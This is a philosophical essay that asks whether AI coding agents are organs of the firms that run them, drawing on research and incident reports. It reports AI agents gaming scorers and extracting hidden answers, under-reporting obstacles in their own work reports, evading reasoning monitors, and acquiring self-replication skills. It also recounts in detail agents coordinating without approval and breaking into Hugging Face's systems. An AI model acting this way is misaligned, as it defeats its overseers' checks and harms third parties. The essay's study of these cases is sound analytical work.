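Sometimes it isn't clear whether a goal belongs to the person or the machine. Barandiaran and Almendros invented the word "midtended" for such cases, which fall between a person's intentions and the tools that extend them. They start from ordinary writing, where the paper or screen only holds the words and the writer works in two loops. In one, she continues the sentence by hand in response to the words already there, often without much planning. In the other, she reads it back and decides whether it says what she meant.

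A language model that suggests how to complete sentences as someone types takes part in the first loop. It has read the writer's earlier documents, and she may accept a phrase as hers although she never wrote it. Barandiaran and Almendros compare this to a shadow that can push you the way you were about to go. They think this relationship is more intimate than those people have had with notebooks or calculators, which don't propose anything.

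A novelist describes the same experience in *Anthropotechnological heteronomy*. The novelist wrote the novel *Internes* by beginning a sentence, letting an AI system continue it, choosing a continuation and going on from there. Some of the machine's suggestions seemed "more me than me". The novelist thinks we should ask what the writer and the machine did to each other, and that it's a mistake to ask how much each contributed.

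Midtention fits a developer who accepts suggested lines of code as she types. It fits the billing run less well, because she typed one sentence and went to do something else. But a form of it can happen afterwards. She asked for a passing test, and the agent reports that in shorter months invoices now fall due on the last day. She reads this and decides it's what she wanted all along. Perhaps it is, or perhaps she accepts it only because the test passes and she is busy.

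### Adopted goals

The difference between accepting something and making it one's own is central to Stiegler's theory. He held that autonomy exists only as adopted heteronomy. A child neither invents nor chooses the alphabet, but by adopting it she becomes able to write things that nobody taught her. The developer likewise got her concern for correct invoices from her training, her employer and perhaps a colleague who once complained about a careless repair. If a goal that comes from outside can't be one's own, then the developer has no goals of her own either.

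An agent therefore can't be disqualified just because its goals come from outside it. Jaeger is right that an algorithm's goals come from elsewhere, but for Stiegler this is true of everyone's goals. Barandiaran and Almendros partly agree with Stiegler, since they say that a being that creates its own norms can also accept commands and make external norms its own. They add that such a being might revolt, and that it may be a safety feature that language models lack this kind of autonomy.

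The novelist goes further and uses Stiegler to argue that human creation and technology are both heteronomous. A writer depends on writing materials, much as Stiegler's architect depends on plans, and a hydroelectric dam depends on the river above it and the city below. On this view neither has real autonomy, only effects that resemble it. But dependence is only half of Stiegler's idea. The other half is adoption, and a dam does not adopt the river it depends on.

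Other definitions of autonomy face the same problem. Andler and Khamassi (2025), in *IA, quo vadis ?*, define it as the capacity to set one's own goals and actions, and to order the actions to reach the goals. They think a general artificial intelligence would need some degree of autonomy. If setting a goal means making one up from nothing, hardly anyone does it. If it means adopting one, the definition needs to explain what adopting a goal involves.

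Stiegler says that adoption requires desire, which machines lack. Like his claim that machines can't choose, this may be true only by definition, so it's more useful to ask how desire changes the way someone behaves. If desire grows out of drives that people have put off satisfying, as Ross says, then someone who desires to do good work should be able to pass up an easy reward to do it, and to change her idea of good work when she learns something new.

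Suppose the developer has adopted the goal of correct invoices. She will check the December ones even if nobody would notice her skipping them, and she will drop the month-end rule if a customer shows her that it's unfair. Two colleagues might do identical work for months for other reasons. One who checks December out of habit might go on checking, but he would keep the unfair rule. Another who works only for praise would drop the rule if the manager approved, but would stop checking when nobody was looking.

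### How hard an agent tries

Some experiments on language models help to tell these cases apart, though researchers didn't design them to test Stiegler. A model can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) wanted to measure only the second in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements were noisy, with a typical error of a tenth of the block's height. Averaging nine measurements of a 9 cm block cuts the typical error from 0.9 cm to 0.3 cm.

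The researchers first tested how well each model estimated a block's height when it had nothing else to do. From this they calculated how tall a tower it would build if it measured just as carefully during the larger task. Their score compares its actual tower with that one:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

For example, the blocks were between 5 and 10 cm tall, so two random ones make a tower of 15 cm on average. Suppose a model measures well enough to build 17 cm towers but builds 16.2 cm towers. Its score is (16.2 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.6. A model that measured less accurately but did its best would score 1 with a shorter tower.

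The study covered eight models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks. Most didn't make full use of their abilities. Every model measured each block fewer times when the measuring was part of a larger job. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements, then went ahead with only one of each block. The models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, so the score seems to reflect something fairly stable about each model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still fell well short of what it could do.

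These are old models, and Everitt and colleagues tested them without a scaffold in one simple setting. They measured only how fully a model pursued the goal in the prompt, and they note that a model may have other goals from training, such as keeping its answers short or finishing promptly. They compare this to animals, which balance any particular goal against saving energy. A model that measured each block only once might have been pursuing one of its goals from training quite well. A low score could therefore mean that the model hardly pursues goals, or that it has some of its own.

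### Holding on to a goal

A goal that somebody has adopted should survive distraction. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four models manage shares for a fictional investment firm. The instructions told the agent, for instance, to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then received news reports and emails that encouraged it to make profits but contained no order to change its goal. A control run had no such pressure. An agent that put 80% of its budget into low-emission companies in the control run and 60% under pressure would have a drift score of 0.2.

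Each model did 20 runs in each condition. When the instructions only stated the goal, drift scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions, and from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to make profits. Drift fell sharply when the instructions added that this was the agent's only goal. The emails worked best when they appealed to values that developers train into models. For example, an email suggesting that the agent could help pension funds by seeking profits was more effective than a blunt demand. The emails seem to have worked partly by appealing to a concern for being helpful that the agent brought to the job.

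In a harder version, the agent had to make profits until the fund reached a certain size, then switch to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of profit-making. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's buying never drifted in 240 runs, some about 100,000 tokens long, though in the hardest runs it was a little slow to sell its old shares.

The researchers also tested why agents drift. A long filler message between the instructions and the decision had little effect, so distance alone didn't explain the drift. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, models drifted more as the number of strings in their logs grew, and the models that had drifted most in the original experiment tended to do worst. Arike and colleagues take this as evidence that agents drift by continuing the patterns in their own logs, but they call it only suggestive because most of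 the correlations weren't statistically significant. If they are right, drifting is more like falling into a habit than changing one's mind, because a model that drifts after random strings hasn't plausibly adopted the goal of writing nonsense.

Newer models resist this pressure much better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, put several through the same simulation, and all but GPT-4o mini kept to their goal for 30 rounds. But when a newer model took over one of GPT-4o mini's drifting runs, it often continued the drift. In one test, the newer models generally recognized that it was time to switch goals and put new money into the right shares, but many didn't sell the old ones. Of the models tested, only GPT-5.1 was consistently resilient. Each experiment had ten runs. A similar experiment in a simulated emergency room gave rather different results, so the effect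 depends a good deal on the setting.

One of their tests bears directly on adoption because it shows whether an agent keeps a goal after the instruction that set it is gone. In all the other experiments, the instruction stayed in the model's input at every step. In this one, the agent sought profits for 15 rounds, and then the researchers replaced the instruction with one to cut emissions. The old goal remained only in the record of what the agent had done. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profits. The version of Sonnet that reasons at length before acting usually switched, and the GPT and Gemini models switched at once.

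Pursuing a goal after the instructions have changed doesn't show that an agent has made the goal its own, since the colleague who checks December out of habit would do the same. Menon and colleagues can't tell whether the two models failed to notice the new instruction or set it aside because of what they had done before. In either case, the developer would want the agent to switch, so an agent that holds on to its goals in this way isn't necessarily better.

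### A goal nobody chose

The goals in these experiments came from an instruction, but training can also produce goals that nobody intended. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, asked whether a model learns to do what its developers want or what it believes is rewarded by the grader, the program that scores its attempts in training. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. The same difficulty arises with an agent that might be pursuing either correct invoices or passing tests.

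They solved this by changing what the model believed about the grader. They wrote a large set of documents, in the style of pretraining text, that described the grader as rewarding finished tasks at all costs and OpenAI's leadership as valuing honesty. A second set described the reverse. They trained one copy of the model on each set and compared how the copies behaved. They avoided stating the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve it, or recognise the test and respond to that.

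The study used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points during its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one coding task, the model could finish the job only by breaking a promise it had made to a supervisor. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
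|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The same trend appeared in a set of 14 coding tests, where the documents described trivial preferences, such as a preference for double quotation marks. As training went on, o3 increasingly sided with the grader against users and developers, while its choices between other authorities changed comparatively little. Training another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 points.

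These were unfinished versions of o3, so the figures don't show how the released model behaves. The trend was also stronger on some coding tests than on others. With the earlier version, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises, probably because both kept mentioning honesty. But the gap between the copies is hard to explain unless the model's behaviour depends on what it believes about the grader.

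The result complicates the claim that an agent gets its goals from its trainers. OpenAI's engineers chose the tasks and the grader, but they didn't choose "do whatever the grader rewards" as a goal. That goal presumably emerged because pursuing it scores well on many kinds of task, and in that sense it is the model's and not theirs. But the behavior it leads to depends entirely on somebody else, since the same model will be mostly honest or mostly dishonest depending on what it thinks the grader wants. The model resembles a colleague whose own goal is to be praised, not to get the invoices right.

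This is good evidence for Stiegler's distinction, but only for the late version of o3. The model took the reward where someone with a desire to keep promises could have passed it up, which in his terms looks more like a drive than a desire. Earlier in training, though, the difference was only 16 points. If sensitivity to the grader changes with training, it doesn't follow from being a machine, and Stiegler's general claim needs another argument.

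A small difference wouldn't prove adoption either, because a model that kept its promises mechanically would also ignore the grader. Adding a case in which the supervisor releases the model from its promise would help. A model that had adopted the norm should keep its promise whatever the grader rewards, but be willing to finish the task once released. This pattern would be strong evidence that the model's behaviour depends on what a promise is for. Stiegler could still say that nothing is at stake for the model, but he would then be relying on the enactive conditions and not on desire.

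Højmark and colleagues leave open why the model follows the grader. It might treat approval as an end in itself, or seek it to protect some other objective, for example by avoiding changes to its weights. Their measure can't distinguish these, because both would make the model's behaviour depend on the grader while the grader is there. The difference matters for whether the goal is the model's own. If the model seeks approval for its own sake, other people can give its goal almost any content. If it seeks approval to protect another objective, it has a goal that its developers don't know about and that it acts to keep, which is close to what Jaeger thought only living things could have.

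The billing company has a smaller version of the same problem. Its agent may have left the failing test alone because it had learned a norm of good workmanship from programmers, or because it had learned that graders penalise deleted tests. The developer could learn more by adding a sentence to the project's instruction file saying that an automatic checker counts only passing tests, and then seeing whether the agent still leaves the test alone, though the agent might recognise the sentence as a trap.

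## Whether dependence on people and infrastructure makes an agent an organ

A coding agent would stop within seconds if its vendor switched off the computers it runs on. An organologist can therefore argue, without settling whose goal the agent pursues, that it is an organ because it can pursue a goal only while people supply it with electricity, tasks and permissions, much as a kidney works only while the body supplies it with blood.

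The reply covers at least four kinds of dependence. Agents depend on chips, power and data centres for their upkeep. Their origin depends on text that people wrote and training tasks that people built. When people delegate to them, they depend on those people for goals, permissions and checking. Their standing depends on someone else's accounts, contracts and legal liability. People can withdraw some of these kinds of support much more easily than others.

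### Paying for the machines

Keeping agents running is expensive. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October 2026, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. These figures are based on customer prices, so OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that each researcher's agents did the equivalent of 5.7 working days per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May.

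OpenAI can end all of this by refusing to run the agents. Several parties could also stop the billing company's agent. The vendor can close the account, the owner of the data centre or the electricity supplier can cut off the vendor, and the billing company can stop paying. If the company ran an openly published model on its own machines, the vendor could no longer stop the agent, but the company still could.

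An agent might become less dependent by getting computers of its own. In 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute published *RepliBench*, which tests the skills an AI would need to replicate itself. These include obtaining resources, copying a model's weights out of a firm's storage, starting a copy on another computer, and keeping the copy running. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded more than half the time in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, or in nine counting only the hardest version of each. The models could rent machines from cloud providers and copy weights past simple security, but they had trouble with identity checks and with keeping copies running reliably.

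The institute concluded that these models posed no credible threat of replicating themselves. Success at separate skills in a controlled test is also weak evidence that an agent could do all of them in turn while people try to prevent it. If an agent had an independent 50% chance of getting through each of the four stages, it would get through all four about 6% of the time. But agents have improved a lot since early 2025, so the failures of Claude 3.7 Sonnet are poor evidence about current agents.

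The identity checks establish whether a customer has the standing to rent a computer, which ordinarily requires being a person or company with a name, a means of payment and a duty to pay. An agent is neither a person nor a company, so the billing company's agent works under the company's account, and the vendor's contract is with the company. If wrong invoices go out, the customers will complain to the company, which may then try to recover its losses from the vendor, but nobody can sue the agent. The agent has standing only through the company, and the company, its bank or a court could take it away.

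An agent can easily use someone else's legal standing, though. If it has the developer's password, it looks like the developer to a cloud provider, and somebody could also open an account for it. The law's refusal to recognise agents probably limits what they can do openly more than what they can do overall.

### Support that nobody can take back

An agent's dependence on people for its origin is different because they have already given their help. The people who wrote the manuals and forum threads in the pretraining text can object to the use of their work in the next model, but the present weights will keep working whatever they do. Similarly, parents can't take back a child's genes, and a grown child isn't an organ of its mother.

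Firms still depend on people for new models, and some have begun to measure how much. OpenAI published reports on this in September, the month it released GPT-6 Astra, and on 18 November, the day it released GPT-6.2 Astra. For GPT-6 Astra, the researchers who worked on pretraining credited every central idea to people and said that models had helped carry the ideas out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, Infobae reports, some of them described working ideas out in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said that the main idea was his own but began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. This sounds like the shared writing that Barandiaran and Almendros call midtended. For both models, the researchers who worked on later training and on safety monitoring credited all the ideas they named to people.

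Four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but this estimate was also very uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff told the METR team that research advanced mainly with AI's assistance and that wholly autonomous contributions were still secondary.

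Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Some of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. The estimate is worth taking seriously because the evaluators saw the data, but readers have to trust them more than usual.

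People also seem hard to replace in deciding what to test. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*. Evaluations are similar to training tasks, since both need a problem and a way of scoring the answer. If agents can't yet design good ones, a firm would miss the support of the people who can. Fortune (2026) describes OpenAI's next target, an automated researcher by March 2028, as a system that could set its own research questions.

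### How long an agent works alone

Delegation is the kind of dependence that has changed most. The best-known figures on it come from METR, which introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes that year, and the horizons of the leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

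To measure a horizon, METR has people and models attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the model's results. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where h is the 50% horizon and b describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 16 hours and b is 1. On a four-hour task the chance is 1 / (1 + 0.25), or 80%. The same agent therefore has a horizon of 16 hours if failing half the time is acceptable, and of four hours if it may fail only one time in five.

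METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a 16-hour horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR also says that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using in May 2026. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. The people whose times METR recorded didn't know the projects, so a two-hour task is what a newly hired contractor could do in two hours. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. GPT-5, with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks near that length and always failed on another third.

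The statistics also have problems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

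METR (2026) had a different difficulty when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The result depended heavily on how the evaluators treated cheating, which they detected more often than in any public model they had tested in the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements. The new set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and models still did worse on work that called for judgement than on coding, Newsroom America reports.

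Figures from inside companies are closer to what a manager wants to know. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on real tasks of up to about nine minutes' work at Google and 16 minutes' at OpenAI. On METR's chart, the leading model of early 2026 has an 80% horizon of four hours. Part of the gap is expected, since an expert on a project works much faster than METR's newcomers. The OpenAI figure also includes Naam's correction for ambiguous requests and broken tools. But he puts the gap between benchmark estimates and real tasks at more than thirtyfold, and familiarity with the project probably can't explain all of that.

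In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gave a more direct measure of dependence. Over the previous six months, more than half of its agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours (again in human time) had involved at least one human intervention. The November report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), has newer figures for tasks that agents finished without help:

| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
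|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, about two-thirds of the longer tasks still failed or needed human intervention. Success varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that serves models to users. OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from researchers choosing different tasks to hand over. The count of interventions is also a rough measure, because it doesn't distinguish a one-word approval from a correction that saved the task.

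Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, presents an index of delegation based on how people and agents share the work. On its scale, an AI system "leads" if it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, and worked fully autonomously in none of the areas measured, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. One Claude model studied how staff had carried them out, and another rated the level of automation (凤凰网, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). It would be useful to see how often human raters agreed with these ratings.

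Even with these doubts, the companies' figures consistently indicate that agents need people less often than they did in the spring but still need them on most long jobs. It is also fairly clear that they need people mainly to decide what to do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that people made most of those decisions in about 400,000 coding sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do the work.

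### Who does the checking

Checking is the part of delegation that people are most likely to give up. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, or about 25 hours of agent work for each person's eight hours. A researcher who spent two hours a day reviewing that work would have less than five minutes for each hour of it.

Anthropic has handed much of the checking of its agents to software. About 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time in August, and an automatic monitor screened every action before it took effect. It blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in the month. Mint reports that a second system reviewed finished work and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, and that about 50 of these went to people. Staff also supervise their own agents, so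 people read other transcripts too. But at the moment an agent acts, the thing that could withdraw its permissions is usually another program, following rules that people set earlier.

Firms have a commercial reason to reduce agents' dependence on human checking. As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review became the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Suppose a team spends 80% of its time writing code and 20% reviewing it. If agents make the writing ten times faster, the whole job takes 28% of the old time, so the team works about 3.6 times faster. Even instantaneous writing would make the team only five times faster. To go faster than that, the team would have to review less or automate the review. By contrast, firms pay for the electricity agents need and otherwise leave that dependence alone.

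People also have to know that something is wrong before they can withdraw a permission. According to OpenAI's own documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted at length in the blogger Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model was more likely than its predecessor to omit known obstacles when it reported on its work. If the billing agent had left the December test out of its description of the repair, the developer's approval would not have been a real check.

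### Infants, tapeworms and employees

Suppose a copy of the coding agent escaped, sold small programs, and used the money to rent a computer from a provider that doesn't check who its customers are. It would still depend on chips, electricity and the provider for its upkeep. But a self-employed programmer who rents an office also depends on her landlord and the power company without being anyone's organ. The billing company would no longer be delegating work to the copy, so it would be odd to keep calling it the company's organ. Its dependence on others for upkeep therefore can't be what made it an organ.

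Adding the other kinds of dependence doesn't show that an agent is an organ. An infant isn't an organ of its parents, though it depends on them in all four ways: they feed it and keep it warm, it came from their bodies, they decide what it may do, and they sign documents on its behalf. Nor is a tapeworm an organ of its host, though it can't live outside one. A firm depends on its customers, on roads and on the courts that recognise it, but it isn't an organ of any of them.

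Stiegler has a particular reason not to argue that an agent is an organ because it depends on people and infrastructure. He holds that human beings can't live without technics, so if dependence were enough, people would be organs of their tools. In his theory, flint axes and alphabets are organs because people need them, even though an axe, once made, can lie in the ground for half a million years without depending on anyone. A heart and a tapeworm both depend on the body, but the heart differs in that the body also depends on it.

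Whether an agent is an organ seems to depend less on what it relies on than on whose ends it serves, including whether its supporter keeps it for that reason. It also seems to depend on whether the supporter can replace the agent or the agent can replace the supporter.

| | Whose ends it mainly serves | Whether its supporter can replace it | Whether it can carry on elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | The body's | Yes, by surgery | Only as the heart of another body |
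| Infant | Its own | No, since the parents want this child | Yes, with other carers |
| Tapeworm | Its own | The host is better off without one | Only in another host |
| Employee | The firm's at work, her own otherwise | Usually | Yes |
| Coding agent | The company's and the vendor's | Yes, with another model | The same weights serve other customers, but the run ends |

The employee is the hardest case for the organologist. During working hours she serves the firm's ends and the firm can replace her, so by these questions her work is a function of the firm. But she is more than an organ, because she has ends of her own outside the job and can leave it (the last column). The agent in the billing run cannot leave, and it has no other ends to pursue when the scaffold ends the loop.

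On ordinary jobs, a coding agent meets the condition about ends. The company keeps it because it repairs the billing program, and the vendor keeps it because companies pay. GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour in METR's tests is a partial exception, since reading the hidden answer helped its score but defeated the evaluators' purpose. One bad job doesn't settle whether an agent is an organ. A diseased kidney is still a kidney, because its function in the body is still to filter blood. A tumour is made of the body's own cells and lives on its blood, but it isn't an organ, because the body gets nothing from its growth. An agent that cheats occasionally is more like the kidney, but if it cheated whenever nobody could see, the company would be paying for something other than repairs.

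The billing company can switch to a rival's model in an afternoon, and the vendor can do without any one customer. It's less clear whether the company could go back to working without an agent. Infobae reports that in an internal poll at OpenAI, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with OpenAI's newest model than with a mid-career engineer equipped with a model from 2024. The poll was small, and the respondents make the product and were only stating a preference, so it doesn't show that they could do without engineers. But it suggests how a company comes to need agents in general while it can replace any particular one. A body depends on its heart in the same way, because any healthy, compatible heart will do but the body must have one. The growing dependence of companies on agents is therefore better evidence for describing agents as organs than the dependence of agents on companies.

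The ancestors of mitochondria, the structures that supply most of a cell's usable energy, were free-living bacteria that became part of other cells. Most of their genes moved to the cell's nucleus, and a mitochondrion can no longer multiply unless the cell supplies the proteins. Biologists call it an organelle, a little organ. By this comparison, an agent is most clearly an organ of whoever controls its copying, at present usually the vendor. The skills in the UK institute's tests matter because an agent that could copy its weights, pay for a machine and keep the copy running would have gained the independence that mitochondria lost, even if somebody else owned every chip it used.

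### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI used its power over upkeep and delegation in the summer of 2026. On 20 July, it discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service that ran its training environments and later restored it with many more restrictions. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August, after early evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, it confined work on that model to more secure environments. It needed no one's agreement for any of this. The pauses support OpenAI's statement in September that "people still set our research priorities" and that people decide whether to expand, pause or release a system.

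They also had less effect on total computing power than on the model's. In the week after 7 August, the computing power that OpenAI allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. These figures imply that the other models had been using nearly three times as much as Astra, and that the total fell by a little over 2%.

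OpenAI itself concludes that computing power remains valuable under new controls and will be put to other uses. This is evidence both for and against describing its models as organs. The firm replaced one model with others within a week, as one would expect if each is an organ that it can swap. But the total amount of machine training it was doing didn't fall by much, and nobody there had to decide to keep it constant, because many researchers each had a use for idle chips.

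A firm that stops alone also has competitors. In June, Anthropic called for a verifiable global way to slow or temporarily pause the development of the most advanced AI, The Next Web reports. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for regulation and a broader slowdown. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia argued that companies would pace themselves, and that President Trump rejected new rules. People could withdraw electricity or chips from every firm at once, but that would take an agreement among governments or rivals, and the people who could make one disagreed about whether they wanted it.

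Outsiders have still less control. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic has promised six METR staff the kind of access its employees have, but the companies still decide whether such evaluators get access. The billing company has no say in whether the vendor pauses training. It can cancel its subscription, but it probably won't want to if its developer no longer understands the billing program.

OpenAI's November release showed how the control might weaken. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model it had released outside the company that met its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, and the company said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet. One safeguard is software that monitors the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Zvi notes that in some of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this monitoring. The monitors could still catch particular attempts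 at sabotage or escape when they had access to both the reasoning and the actions. In July, OpenAI had shut its agents down only after it found out what they had done.

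## What could count against the organ description: the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

An organologist could say that the agents OpenAI shut down in July 2026 were organs of the firm that had gone wrong, just as a failing kidney is still a kidney. But if an agent that repairs the billing program is a healthy organ and one that breaks into another company's servers is a diseased organ, it is hard to think of anything an agent could do that would show it wasn't an organ. The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory has to rule something out, because otherwise no observation could test it. General organology may rule out nothing that an agent could do, or it may rule out things that some agents have already done.

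The agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt 2026) gives the fullest account of the agents' behavior. Two of its authors work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, 26 August.

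### From the first message to the discovery

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether an agent can turn a particular weakness in a program into a working attack. It had switched off some of the safeguards that apply to its customers' agents to find out the most its models could do. From 7 July it launched tens of thousands of agents, each intended to work alone. About 95% of the agents that took part in the break-in ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and didn't intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use.

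Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help in a software service that all the agents shared. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting there. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files there without approval from anyone at OpenAI. OpenAI's containment failed, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which peaked on 11 July.

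Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, and all eleven of the attack's main coordinators had stopped by early that day. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, though they suspect that an outside process ended the runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its data was affected. On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI's staff to strange activity in its research systems, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, so the companies were probably investigating the same break-in. By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model.

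According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had missed several chances to find out sooner. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to an earlier ExploitGym run whose agents were already using the shared service as a message board, and the people on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. The service broke down under the agents' traffic on 4 July, and OpenAI replaced it, which wiped the messages. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the new board appeared a day later.

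### What the agents were after

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers to the test and may not have regarded this as cheating. OpenAI also concluded in August that they were looking for solutions, but Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, the program that decides whether an agent has passed. The investigators used software to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or the records of earlier attempts, and 66 in obtaining infrastructure or credentials that agents could share. It labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators didn't check these classifications in detail, and they think the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

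The agents attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how to fool a check that didn't exist. Within hours, they had worked out how to calculate the answer that each task required. But they had also read the research paper behind ExploitGym, and inferred from it that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended weakness. OpenAI's version had no such check, so an agent could have got a perfect score by submitting the calculated answers.

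Many of the agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside what their instructions allowed, so Fortune's suggestion that they didn't see what they were doing as cheating hasn't held up. The report's descriptions of what agents believed or wanted are based mostly on this written reasoning and on what the agents then did.

The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in, to read about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They warn that it often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading and may have made the agents' coordination look more impressive than it was. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. The investigators say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

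### A malfunctioning organ of the firm

Stiegler never wrote about such a case, but his scheme extends to it. The agents belonged to OpenAI, just as the coding agent belongs to the billing company. Their function was to show how well OpenAI's models could attack software in a prescribed way, and they stopped performing that function when they turned to the scorer.

An organologist would look for the cause in how OpenAI had made and used the agents, and much of the cause did lie there. OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time, although the interface had no way to set it. The agent took control of the machine and changed the time, and the training program rewarded this. Such probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. On 12 May, another agent in training lacked a file it needed and left a note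 asking whether any other agent had it. More agents found notes like this and added their own.

The research model was in training while this earlier board existed, and OpenAI thinks rewards for using improvised channels probably made a message board a more obvious idea. In organological terms, the notes were tertiary retentions, and training turned the practice of leaving and reading them into a habit stored in the weights. This would explain why wiping the messages in July made so little difference.

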